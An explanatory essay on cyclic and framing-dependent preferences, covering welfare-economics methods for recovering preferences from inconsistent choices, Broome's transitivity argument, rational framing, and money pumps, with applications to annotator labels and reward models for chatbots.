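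But as with cycles in the Luce model, this result comes from treating a small panel as the whole population. If a preference model learned the population's true choice rates, the answer with the highest weight would beat every other, and Nash learning would always give that answer.

The penalty for departing from the original model also affects how varied the answers are. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the first of two answers, and the original model gives each half the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, standard RLHF would produce the preferred answer 99.98 percent of the time and Nash learning 88 percent of the time. Without a penalty, both methods would always produce it.

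### Whether a random answer is a good answer

The best argument for the von Neumann mixture is that there is no single answer a majority would rather have. If a chatbot always gives A, most people would choose C instead, and if it always gives C, most would choose B.

This guarantee is a weaker reason to use the mixture than it sounds. The mixture wins exactly half the time against each answer it uses, so people who compared it with a chatbot that always gave A would be evenly divided. Users also don't face an opponent who searches for an answer that would beat the one they get. The guarantee matters most to a company whose competitors can do that.

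The mixture also does not generally represent minorities. If 60 percent of people prefer one of two answers, the solution always gives that answer and never the one the other 40 percent prefer. The mixture depends only on choice rates, so it is the same whether people feel strongly or hardly care.

Whether a mixture is a good response to a cycle also depends on what caused the cycle. If annotators made mistakes, a mixture copies their errors into the chatbot's behaviour, and collecting more labels would work better. If different groups want different things, a random choice will often give people who want a short answer a long one. A chatbot that asked users what they wanted, or remembered it from earlier conversations, could satisfy both groups. Randomness is easiest to defend when the chatbot can't learn what the user wants and any of the answers would do, as with a request for a poem.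 It is much harder to defend for medical advice, where two patients with the same question could receive different recommendations by chance.

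## Deciding which choices count: proposals from welfare economics

If someone picks A under one description of the options and B under another, her choices alone don't show which is better for her. Nash learning avoids this problem by working from overall choice rates. Welfare economists can't avoid it, because they use people's choices to judge whether a policy makes those people better off. They have proposed several ways to decide which choices should count, and these can give different answers even on a single invented dataset.

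A chatbot app lets users choose how long its answers should be. It always lists the lengths on offer from shortest to longest, but it has two layouts. The full layout shows every length at once. The compact layout shows only the first, and users have to tap "more" to see the rest. One user, Ana, makes 100 choices:

| Layout | Lengths on offer | Ana's choice | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | Short, medium | Short | 45 |
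| Compact | Medium, long | Medium | 45 |
| Full | Short, long | Long | 5 |
| Full | Short, medium, long | Medium | 5 |

Her choices between pairs form a cycle: short over medium, medium over long, and long over short.

### Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that A is better for someone than B if and only if she never chooses B when A is available. Ana never chose long when medium was available, so medium is better for her than long. She never chose short when long was available, so long is better than short. But she chose short over medium in the compact layout, and medium from a menu that included short in the full layout, so the criterion doesn't rank short and medium. We can't infer from the other two comparisons that medium is better than short, because the relation need not be transitive.

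It can't contain a cycle, though, as long as we know what she would choose from every menu. Suppose it ranked medium above long, long above short, and short above medium. Ana has to choose one when offered all three. If she chooses short, she has chosen it when long was available, so long can't rank above short. Choosing medium or long leads to a similar contradiction, and the argument works for cycles of any length.

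The argument fails if the data contain only choices between two options. Without the last row of the table, the data would include no case where Ana chose medium when short was available, so short would rank above medium and complete the cycle. Many preference datasets for chatbots contain only choices between two options, so a developer who applied the criterion to them could get a ranking with cycles.

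Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling a choice. But it may rank very few, because one contrary choice leaves a pair unranked, however many choices went the other way. Suppose someone prefers A to B but picks B by mistake 10 percent of the time. After 20 choices between them, there is an 88 percent chance that she has picked B at least once, so that the criterion no longer ranks A above B. More data therefore tends to leave fewer pairs ranked. Ana's ranking of long above short could also be lost with more data, since the app never offered her that pair in the compact layout.

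To rank more pairs, a researcher can set some choices aside. Bernheim and Rangel would mainly do this when the person misunderstood what she was choosing between, because she overlooked an option, forgot a relevant fact or misjudged the consequences. Evidence of the misunderstanding has to come from something other than the choices themselves, such as a test of her knowledge. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who know that traffic comes from the right but look only to the left before stepping into the road, which nobody takes as evidence that they want to be run over.

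If the app's logs show that Ana never tapped "more", she never saw the second option in the compact layout, and we can drop those 90 choices. Her other ten choices imply that she ranks medium first, long second and short last.

Bernheim and Rangel object to the alternative of asking Ana which of her choices should count. They argue that her answer would be another choice, also made in particular circumstances, and that we would need a reason to let it overrule the others.

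### Modelling the frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write each choice as c(A, f), where A is the menu and f is the frame. A frame is anything observable that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as which option is the default. In this notation, Ana's first row is c({short, medium}, compact) = short.

Without information about the frame, choice data can be useless for inferring preferences. Salant and Rubinstein describe a shopper who multiplies each product's value to her by the number of advertisements for it, then buys the product with the highest result. With enough advertising, she might buy any product from any menu, so we could learn nothing about her preferences from her purchases alone. We could learn more if we also knew the frame, which here is the number of advertisements for each product. For example, if she bought a product advertised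 once over another advertised four times, the first must be worth at least four times as much to her as the second.

In another of their models, a person considers only the first n options in some order of attention and picks her favourite among them. This model explains all 100 of Ana's choices if she considers one option in the compact layout and every option in the full layout. Her choices in the compact layout then reveal her order of attention (short, medium, long), and those in the full layout reveal her preferences (medium, long, short).

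This conclusion depends on the model being right. If Ana taps "more" every time, she knows about the medium answer when she chooses the short one, and the model is wrong. Salant and Rubinstein also think that choice and well-being are separate, so even a ranking that explains all of someone's choices might not show what is good for them.

### The ranking that needs the fewest swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ranking closest to a person's choices. To score a ranking, they count, for each choice, the available options ranked above the one she chose, and add up the counts. Each of these options would have to swap places with the chosen one for the ranking to fit the choice. The ranking with the lowest total is their best approximation to her preferences.

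The ranking short, medium, long requires 10 swaps, one for each of the five times Ana chose long over short and one for each of the five times she chose medium from all three. The ranking medium, long, short requires 45, one for each time she chose short over medium. The other four rankings each require at least 50, so the method puts short first and long last.

| Method | Short or medium? | Medium or long? | Short or long? |
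|---|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel, all choices | Not ranked | Medium | Long |
| Bernheim and Rangel, full layout only | Medium | Medium | Long |
| Salant and Rubinstein's attention model | Medium | Medium | Long |
| Fewest swaps | Short | Medium | Short |

The swaps method ranks short above long even though Ana never chose short when long was available. It does so because it uses all the choices together, and 90 of them support short over medium and medium over long.

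Counting swaps also accounts for how serious a contradiction is. Apesteguia and Ballester applied their method to an earlier experiment in which 128 people chose between bundles of two goods from 11 menus. For one participant, dropping two choices would have removed every contradiction, but fitting all 11 choices to a ranking took five swaps. For another, three choices would have had to be dropped, but three swaps were enough because each contradiction was mild. This advantage disappears when the data contain only pairs, because each contradiction then counts as one swap and the method finds the ranking that disagrees with the fewest labels.

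Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the method recovers a person's true ranking if, for every pair, she chooses the better option more often than the worse one from menus that contain both. This condition holds for many kinds of random error, including the kind in Luce's model. Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge that it can fail when people overlook options. If Ana never tapped "more", the method recovers the order of the app's list instead of her preferences.

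The result also depends on how often Ana saw each layout. If she had chosen the same way but seen the full layout 90 times and the compact one 10 times, the ranking medium, long, short would have won easily, with only five swaps. A company could therefore change its estimate of what Ana wants just by collecting more data from one layout.

### Relying on people the frame doesn't affect

The first three methods need many choices from one person, preferably in several frames. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) presents a method for data in which each person chooses only once. Suppose the company randomly assigns 200 other users to the compact or full layout and asks each of them to choose between short and medium answers. Of the 100 users given the compact layout, 80 choose short, compared with 40 of the 100 given the full layout.

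Assume that the compact layout never pushes anyone away from short. Then the 20 percent who chose medium in the compact layout would have chosen it in the full layout too. Likewise, the 40 percent who chose short in the full layout would also have chosen it in the compact one. Since the company assigned layouts at random, we can add these figures and estimate that 60 percent of users choose consistently. If consistent users prefer what they choose, two-thirds of them prefer short. In general, if a share p choose an option in the frame that favours it and a share q choose it in the other frame, the share of consistent people who prefer it is

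q/(q + 1 − p)

The same calculation works for the Asian disease problem, where 72 percent chose the sure option under one wording and 22 percent under the other. Half of the students were consistent, and 44 percent of those preferred the sure option.

We can extend the result to all users only if we assume that their preferences are unrelated to whether the frame affects their choices. Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many settings, and it could easily fail here. Users who prefer short answers are consistent whether or not they tap "more", because the compact layout shows them what they want. Users who prefer medium answers are consistent only if they tap. If everyone in the full layout chose the length they liked, only 40 percent of all users prefer short answers, compared with 67 percent of consistent users.

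Without this assumption, the share of all users who prefer short could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. If the layout might also push some users the other way, the range widens to between 20 and 100 percent.

Goldin and Reck suggest two ways to narrow the range. Researchers can compare consistent and inconsistent people who are alike in other respects, such as education, or they can vary something, such as time pressure, that makes people more susceptible to the frame without changing what they prefer. In their study of workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling. Assuming that everyone shared the consistent employees' preferences would therefore have underestimated how many employees preferred to enroll.

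This is probably the easiest of the four methods to apply to annotators' labels, because a developer only has to randomise the wording or the order of the answers and record which version each annotator saw. It is riskier for order than for wording, because some annotators may lean towards the first answer and others towards the second. That would violate the assumption that a frame pushes everyone in the same direction.

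### Whether there is an inner preference to recover

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise the approach behind much of this work. They argue that behavioural economists often treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, the economist should "purify" the person's choices by removing the errors the shell introduces, and then satisfy the consistent preferences underneath. Infante and colleagues see no psychological reason to believe that those consistent preferences exist.

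They ask us to imagine a cafeteria customer who tends to take cake when it is at the front of the display and fruit when it is not. Even with complete information, perfect attention and unlimited powers of reasoning, he might still feel more like cake when it is at the front. This wouldn't be illogical and needn't involve any false belief, so his choices could still depend on the display without there being any error to remove.

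This criticism matters most for people whose equally informed choices conflict, and for anyone who constructs a preference when asked. If Ana didn't see the medium option, she chose without a relevant fact, and we can find out what she would choose with it by showing her every length in the compact layout. If she still chose short, there would be no error to correct, and her two equally informed choices would conflict.

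Sugden's alternative is to judge a situation by the opportunities it gives people. He first proposed this in 2004 and developed it in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018). In his view, it is in a person's interest to have more options, even if her preferences among them are unstable. The company would let Ana change the length whenever she liked, without needing to work out which length she really prefers.

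That is sensible advice for designing an app, but less useful for training a model. When Ana types a question, the chatbot has to produce some answer before she can ask for a different one. The criterion also can't easily compare two sets of options unless one contains the other. And some people, such as those in the Berkeley experiment who wanted to commit to a work plan, would rather have fewer options.

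Bernheim replied to such criticisms in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021), arguing that his approach doesn't depend on a consistent inner agent. He had explained in earlier work that the framework he developed with Rangel defines welfare directly in terms of choice rather than underlying well-being or objectives. If someone's well-informed choices conflict, neither option is clearly better for her under this framework. A choice counts as a mistake only if she misunderstood her options.

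This is a good defence of his own criterion, but the more often people construct their preferences, the fewer options the criterion can rank. The reply also does little to defend the other methods. The swaps method and fitting a Bradley-Terry model always produce a ranking, even for someone who has none. Goldin and Reck's extension to the whole population assumes that people swayed by the frame have a preference too, though they accept that someone who doubts this can limit the analysis to the consistent group.

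### Norms instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They say that people construct preferences from their values, their reasons and the norms they accept, and that a score for each option loses most of this. Someone may value both honesty and kindness without having a fixed rate for trading one against the other. The paper proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects negotiate and agree on.

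We already judge many professionals this way. A doctor who prescribes unnecessary antibiotics because a patient wants them is not doing her job well, even if the patient's preference is consistent. If Ana's app were a mathematics tutor, its developers could ask how much explanation a student needs to follow a proof, instead of how long an answer Ana likes.

This would also change the meaning of contradictory labels. If annotators judge whether an answer meets an agreed standard, an annotator who gives conflicting verdicts on the same answer has probably misapplied the standard, so it is reasonable to treat the contradiction as noise. This is less reasonable if the standard is vague, or if it contains a rule like the flat-hunter's, which can produce cycles even when applied correctly.

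Standards also leave many questions open. A general-purpose assistant's role may rule out deception and dangerous advice, but it hardly determines whether a poem should rhyme or an answer should be two paragraphs long. A developer still has to learn what users prefer on those questions.

People's judgments about norms may be no more stable than their other preferences. The philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested endorsed different moral principles depending on the order in which they had read the cases. Negotiation might help, because people have to give reasons and answer objections, which annotators working alone rarely do. A developer could test this by asking several groups to negotiate standards for the same role, wording the questions differently for each group, and comparing the results.

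## When a change of context is a good reason to choose differently

Someone who follows a norm can seem inconsistent. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) describes a dinner guest who finds one apple left in the bowl and doesn't take it, because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to come in for tea, but would have gone home if he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine.

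Both people violate regularity, but neither has made a mistake. A second apple makes the guest more likely to take the first, and the offer of cocaine makes the woman more likely to leave. The guest is following a norm about last helpings, and would follow it no matter how much he knew about the apples. The woman acts on what she learns about her host from the offer. If she had already known that he kept cocaine in the house, she would have refused even when he offered only tea.

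Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. This raises a difficulty for methods that sort choices by frame, because Salant and Rubinstein define frames as irrelevant. A researcher who treats the number of apples as a frame has already assumed that manners don't matter.

### Broome's argument about transitivity

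The philosopher John Broome made a similar point about transitivity in the early 1990s. He was arguing against a view inspired by David Hume, that rationality forbids inconsistent sets of preferences but never a single preference taken alone. Broome's argument, which Filipović (2024) discusses in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
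2. Some cycles look rational. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home.
3. A finer description removes his cycle. If staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes, he ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home as a coward.
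4. The same step removes any cycle. If someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Unless something limits such splitting, transitivity forbids nothing.
5. To limit it, we have to say that some differences can't justify a preference. We can refuse to count "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as two outcomes, or we can count them as two but require the person to be indifferent between them.
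6. Either rule condemns certain preferences in themselves, which the Humean view doesn't allow.

Broome concludes that consistency can't be all there is to rationality. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. His preferences also become transitive if we treat buying Fiat when Renault is the alternative and buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative as different options. Most of us would like a theory that counts Maurice's preferences as rational but not Herb's.

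Some philosophers deny the first premise. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that transitivity is a requirement only in some cases. His argument relies on weighing differences nonlinearly, as the flat-hunter did when she squared the minutes saved. Veit, in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, also defends the rationality of some intransitive preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, list situations in which even a reflective person might choose in cycles, such as choosing for a group by an ethically justified rule. If these philosophers are right, Maurice's preferences need no redescription. Filipović also favours keeping the options as home, Rome and mountaineering, and giving up transitivity as a universal requirement, but he leaves the question of where it does apply to later work.

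One could instead deny the second premise and call Maurice irrational, on the grounds that staying home is the same outcome whatever he turned down, but this would concede Broome's point. It implies that it is irrational to care whether a choice is cowardly, impolite or disloyal when that depends on the alternatives, which is itself a judgment about what it is rational to care about.

James Dreier objected to the fourth premise in 1996, arguing that splitting an option commits a person to further preferences, so transitivity still rules out some combinations of them. Maurice, for example, must prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because turning down mountaineering makes staying at home cowardly, but he can imagine it. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive. Filipović replies that Herb could easily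 have all the imaginary preferences he needs to pass this test, so it excludes some people but not the ones we most want to exclude.

In 2020 Mamou challenged the last step. He argued that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything the person cares about, and that a separate theory determines the description. Humeans can then say that decision theory requires only consistency. But Herb cares whether Volkswagen is on offer, so his description would include that. Any rule excluding it would have to come from the separate theory, and Broome's problem would reappear there.

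We can accept Broome's conclusion and still not know which differences count. Filipović imagines that Maurice turns down a trip to the mountains, stays home and watches a documentary about mountains, and feels silly. Broome would ask whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome. That is hard to answer without first deciding whether Maurice's preference is reasonable.

Anyone who designs a reward model has to make the same decision. The model's inputs are usually just the prompt and one answer. If they also included the other answer shown, the instructions, the date and the annotator's identity, two labels would almost never contradict each other. But then no label would show what anyone would choose in a new situation.

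### What a description tells the listener

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that a listener may have good reason to respond differently to two descriptions even when they describe the same thing, as "half full" and "half empty" do. Such descriptions are logically equivalent, meaning that each is true whenever the other is, but a speaker's choice between them can still reveal something relevant. Responding to them differently is irrational only if they are also "information equivalent", meaning that the speaker's choice reveals nothing relevant.

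Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, explain that speakers tend to mention whichever feature is more abundant than they expected. In one of their experiments, people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had five white sides and one black, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that the rarer colour often came up more than people would expect. When the result was three black and three white, 83 percent of people described it by the number of blacks if black was the rarer colour on the die, but only 36 percent did so if black was the more common one.

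A listener can use this to infer which colour was rarer on the die. Suppose she knows that three of the six rolls came up black and considers both kinds of die equally likely. If the speaker says "black came up three times out of six", the probability that black was the rarer colour rises from 50 percent to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 percent.

Listeners seem to draw such inferences. In another experiment, the researchers gave people a full glass of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set down "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to set down the glass that had started full. The same happened when the glasses ended up a quarter and three-quarters full. In follow-up questionnaires, people showed no sign of knowing what the experiment was about.

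Speakers also reveal what they think of something by how they describe it. When people read about a brilliant research team and a hopeless one with the same success rate, they were more likely to describe the brilliant team by its successes and the hopeless one by its failures. A manager who hears only the failure rate therefore has some reason to think less of the team, and a patient who hears a treatment's mortality rate has some reason to suspect that the rate is higher than usual. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same explanation for ground beef, in which calling it "75% lean" suggests that beef is typically less lean than that.

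This is good evidence that wording carries information, but it only shows that people are right to respond in a certain direction. They may still respond too strongly, or for reasons other than that information, such as the pleasant associations of "lean". In most framing experiments, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it carries no real information, and a participant who knew that should ignore the wording.

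The evidence is weaker for the Asian disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of both programs, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81 percent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. If both preferences are equally common, a committee that hears the sure option described in terms of deaths should infer a 73 percent chance that the speaker prefers the gamble. But whichever program they preferred, most people described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths. The standard problem describes both programs in the same terms, and Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how much a listener can learn from that.

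### What a menu tells the chooser

A first-time camper might not know how waterproof a tent needs to be. If she expects to camp about as often as a shop's other customers, the middle-priced tent is a sensible guess. That is the £150 tent if the shop stocks tents at £80, £150 and £300, but the £300 tent if it stocks them at £150, £300 and £600. Her choice between the £150 and £300 tents changes with the range, producing the compromise effect, although all she wants is a tent that suits her.

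*Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) shows that rational buyers who know less than sellers can learn about products from the range on offer, so a change in the range can change what they choose. This can explain choice overload, in which people buy less when offered more options. A shop with only two jams probably stocks the most popular ones, so someone who knows nothing about jam can safely pick either. With 24 jams, a random pick is riskier. Sellers can exploit these inferences by adding an expensive model they hardly expect to sell, to make the next most expensive one look ordinary. A buyer who suspects this should infer less from the range.

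Inferences from menus can even produce a cycle. In an example adapted from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa (1957), a diner doesn't trust an unfamiliar kitchen with steak, so she chooses chicken over steak. If the menu includes frog's legs, she infers that the cook is skilled, and from a skilled cook she likes steak best, then frog's legs, then chicken. Offered two dishes at a time, she chooses chicken over steak, steak over frog's legs, and frog's legs over chicken. If she knew beforehand how good the cook was, her choices would follow a ranking.

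Johannes Müller-Trede, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2015 that reasonable uses of context can lead to preference cycles. People who don't know what counts as a good value on some attribute may judge it by the options in front of them, so their standard changes from pair to pair. This could plausibly explain cycles in choices among unfamiliar products or technical answers. It is less likely to explain the cycles in choices among Tversky's gambles, because people already know what $5 is worth.

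### Valuing one thing in two ways

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in his 2020 book *Frame It Again*. He argues that someone can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions even when she knows they describe the same thing and has nothing left to infer. His best-known example is Agamemnon, whose fleet can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess to failing his men, and failing his men to murdering his daughter, although he knows that obeying the goddess and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks that each description draws attention to real reasons, and that a rational person can respond to both. Żuradzki (2022) suggests in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* that rational framing effects may be even more common than Bermúdez assumes.

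Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, replies that Bermúdez pays too little attention to whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent. If they aren't, we can't learn anything about framing effects or rationality from people responding differently to them. This is a fair criticism of how people interpret the experiments, but it doesn't apply to Agamemnon, who knows that he is thinking of one act under different descriptions.

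We could describe Agamemnon as having two partial preferences, one for obedience and one against killing his child, each with everything else equal. Having both is not irrational, but he has to act once, and neither preference tells him what to do overall. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (Sher and McKenzie, 2022) offers a better defence of rational framing, pointing out that description invariance presupposes complete preferences. If Agamemnon has no overall ranking of the two courses of action, reason permits either, and he contradicts no settled preference if the description leads him to choose one of them. It is then reasonable for him to waver, but a learner has no grounds for treating the description he happened to hear as evidence of which act he values more.

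### Tests for an annotator's choices

When annotators' choices change with the context, a developer can ask three questions:

- Does an annotator who sees both versions endorse the difference?
- Does the context carry information relevant to the choice?
- Does the difference survive when both versions state that information?

The first is the easiest to ask but the hardest to interpret. People may defend a difference because they feel challenged, or drop it to look consistent, and the choice-blindness experiments cast doubt on any reasons they give. In *Are framing effects reasonable*, people read one argument that it is a mistake to rate the same beef differently when it is described as lean or as fatty, and another that the wording carries information. Afterwards they considered different ratings slightly more reasonable, but they were also more likely to give both descriptions the same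 rating. What people say about a difference should therefore count as separate evidence from what they do about it.

Answering the third question requires an experiment with four groups, one for each combination of wording and information. If a rewording shifts choices by 20 percentage points, a developer would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that the added information removes the whole shift. This assumes that opinion is fairly evenly split and each person answers once. If the shift remains, either the annotators care about the context itself or it affects them in a way they wouldn't defend. The first question helps to tell which.

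Suppose an annotator approves of an answer about a painkiller when she sees it alone, but marks it down when she sees it beside a second answer that warns against taking the drug with alcohol. She learned about this risk from the second answer. To check whether that is why she lowered her rating, the developer can give other annotators the warning and show them the first answer alone. If they also mark it down, the information caused the change. The annotator would probably stand by her lower rating, so the developer should keep it and give future annotators the relevant facts.

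The words "allow" and "forbid" are harder to judge. Annotators might oppose allowing a chatbot to write insulting jokes about politicians, but also oppose forbidding it. They may suspect that "forbid" means punishing users who ask, while "not allow" means only that the chatbot declines. The developer can state in both versions that the chatbot would only decline. If their answers then agree, the annotators had been answering two different questions, and the developer should use the labels that match the actual policy. If their answers still conflict and they defend the difference, perhaps because they think a ban needs a stronger justification than a refusal of permission, they are valuing one policy in two ways. The developer could then record that the annotators have no settled view, or show them both wordings and ask them to decide.

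An annotator might also favour whichever answer appears on the left. The first item on a page of search results is usually the best match, and she may assume the same is true here. If the developer randomises the order, position carries no information, and the developer should tell her so. If she still favours the left and can give no reason for it when shown both orders, her preference for that side is not evidence about the answers, and the developer can average it out.

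## Whether markets, arbitrage and consistency checks remove contradictions

Telling an annotator that an option's position carries no information gives her a reason to correct herself. Researchers have tried stronger measures, such as taking money from people whose choices conflict, having them trade repeatedly in a market, or showing them the rule they broke. Survey designers and AI developers sometimes delete the conflicting answers. All of these can make choices more consistent, but this helps a learner only if the consistent choices are closer to what people want.

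### The money pump

The flat-hunter chose flat A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose a landlord owns all three, and she would pay £10 to move from any flat to one she prefers.

1. She starts in A with £1,000. The landlord offers her C for £10, and she accepts.
2. He offers her B for £10, and she accepts because she prefers B to C.
3. He offers her A for £10, and she accepts because she prefers A to B.

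She is back in A with £970. She would rather have A and £1,000, so acting on her preferences has left her worse off by her own standards. After 33 rounds she has £10 left. Defenders of transitivity conclude that her preferences are irrational.

One objection is that she might foresee this. Suppose the landlord makes no more offers once she refuses one. She can predict that if she accepts B, she will go on to accept A. The second offer is therefore a choice between staying in C and ending up in A with £20 less. She prefers C, so she refuses, having paid £10 for one move that she wanted.

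Foresight doesn't protect her from a more persistent landlord, as the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000. Suppose he will visit three times whatever she says, each time offering the flat she prefers to her current one. She will accept on the last visit and, knowing this, on the second too. If she refuses the first offer, she will end up in B, having paid £20, and if she accepts it, she will end up back in A, having paid £30. She would pay £10 to have A rather than B, so she accepts the first offer as well.

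She could still decide at the start to refuse every offer. To stick to this, she would have to turn down a move she would prefer to make on the last visit. Defenders of the money-pump argument can reply that she is then no longer acting on her preferences. But she can keep choosing in a cycle whenever she faces only one pair, and adopt a policy of never paying to return to a flat she has already left. The argument shows that she can't safely act on all three preferences in every sequence of offers, but not that she will lose money or should change any of them.

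The argument also assumes that each choice reflects a preference worth paying for. Someone who flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle a quarter of the time but has no reason to pay for any swap. The advisor who changes buildings each day might pay to move her meetings, but each payment gets her a shorter walk. Moving flat also costs far more than £10, and few landlords know which tenants have cyclic preferences.

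### Pumping people in the laboratory

An experimenter can easily use preference reversals to build a money pump, like the round of trades in which Lichtenstein and Slovic's student would have lost 150 points.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made people go through with trades that exploited any conflict between their choices and their prices. People quickly learned to give answers that the experimenters couldn't exploit, and they avoided reversals with new bets too.

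The effect can also carry over to choices with no money at stake. In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), people who had experienced this kind of discipline made fewer reversals even when the choices were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did this by lowering their stated values, mainly for the long shot, rather than by changing which bet they chose. This fits earlier evidence that overpriced long shots cause most reversals.

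However, people may have learned only that high prices are dangerous. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren in which a money pump also made people put lower values on unlikely prizes in unrelated tasks. Hypothetical examples of money pumps worked as well as real losses. If the original values were too high, lowering them was a useful correction. But a person who lowers every price out of caution can pass a consistency test while understating what a bet is worth to her.

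Loomes and colleagues also doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from these experiments. Outside confidence tricks, people rarely lose money within minutes because of an obvious contradiction in their choices.

### Why competition can protect people without changing them

In a competitive market, rival traders may prevent anyone from exploiting an inconsistent person. Suppose a present-biased person values any future payment at 90% of its amount (β = 0.9) and is due to receive $100 in 30 days. A trader with no rivals offers to replace it with $110 in 31 days for a fee of $5 today. She values the improvement at $9, so she accepts. On day 30, the trader offers her $100 in cash for the $110 due the next day. She now values the $110 at $99, so she accepts again. She ends up with the $100 she was originally due, but has lost the $5 fee.

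If other traders were competing for her business, they would bid nearly $110 on day 30, and the first trader couldn't buy the claim back so cheaply. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general result of this kind for consumers with many kinds of time preference and any beliefs about their own future behaviour. Under perfect competition, none of these consumers makes a series of trades that simply leaves them with less than they started with, though a monopolist could exploit them.

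Competition doesn't make these consumers consistent, though, and market outcomes still differ from what they would be if consumers had standard preferences. So the absence of money pumps is no evidence that people have consistent preferences.

The result is weaker when trading is costly. Such losses are then plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour, according to an earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004). In the example, a naive person would pay the $5, but a sophisticated person would refuse because they would foresee selling the $110 on day 30.

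### What traders learn from a market

People usually ask for more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it, a gap known as the endowment effect. In 2003 the economist John List studied sports card traders and found that the gap was smallest among the most experienced. Trading may have made them more consistent, but people who don't get attached to their possessions may also be more likely to become traders.

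Researchers can separate these explanations by giving some people market experience. List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, did this in a field experiment with more than 380 people aged 6 to 18, testing whether their choices fitted a consistent set of preferences. In *The Market* (2004), they report considerable evidence that markets make people more rational. But List (2002) had found that even professional card dealers sometimes valued a set of cards less when it contained more cards.

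One reason people may become more consistent in a market experiment is that they correct mistakes that cost them money. A market corrects a mistake this way only if the mistake changes whether someone trades. Suppose a buyer values a bet at £4 but bids only £3. If the price is £3.50, she misses a bargain and has a reason to bid more next time. If the price is £6, she wouldn't have wanted the bet anyway, so she learns nothing from her low bid.

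The other reason is that people who are unsure what something is worth to them may adjust their valuation towards the last price they saw. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found this in a 2003 experiment with bets and called it shaping. Shaping could make the endowment effect seem to disappear in a common kind of auction. When ten people bid to buy a mug and the second-highest bid sets the price, the price is above most bids, so bids rise if people move towards it. When ten people offer to sell a mug and the second-lowest offer sets the price, the price is below most offers, so offers fall. The gap between bids and offers could then close without anyone discovering what a mug is worth to them.

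In 2001, Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler ran repeated auctions for mugs under two pricing rules. In second-price auctions, buyers' bids rose and sellers' asking prices fell. When the ninth-ranked bid or offer set the price, bids fell and asking prices rose, which widened the gap between them. This is hard to explain if repetition simply reveals what people wanted all along. But in a 1999 analysis of auctions for possibly contaminated sandwiches, List and Jason Shogren found that earlier prices had only a small effect on bids, and none when people had fuller information about the risk.

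In their 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues controlled for shaping, the tendency of traders to move their bids or asking prices towards the market price. They used the median bid or asking price as the market price, because it stays the same when everyone else moves towards it. They had 175 students trade two bets in groups of five or seven, over six rounds. The likely bet had an 81 percent chance of £4, and the long shot had a 19 percent chance of £18. After all the auctions, each student chose between the bets.

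The gap between buying and selling values shrank for both bets. For the median traders, who set the price, it was no longer statistically significant by the sixth round. But preference reversals were as common as before:

| Students who reversed | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the likely bet, valued the long shot more | 49 | 42 |
| Selling: chose the long shot, valued the likely bet more | 10 | 19 |
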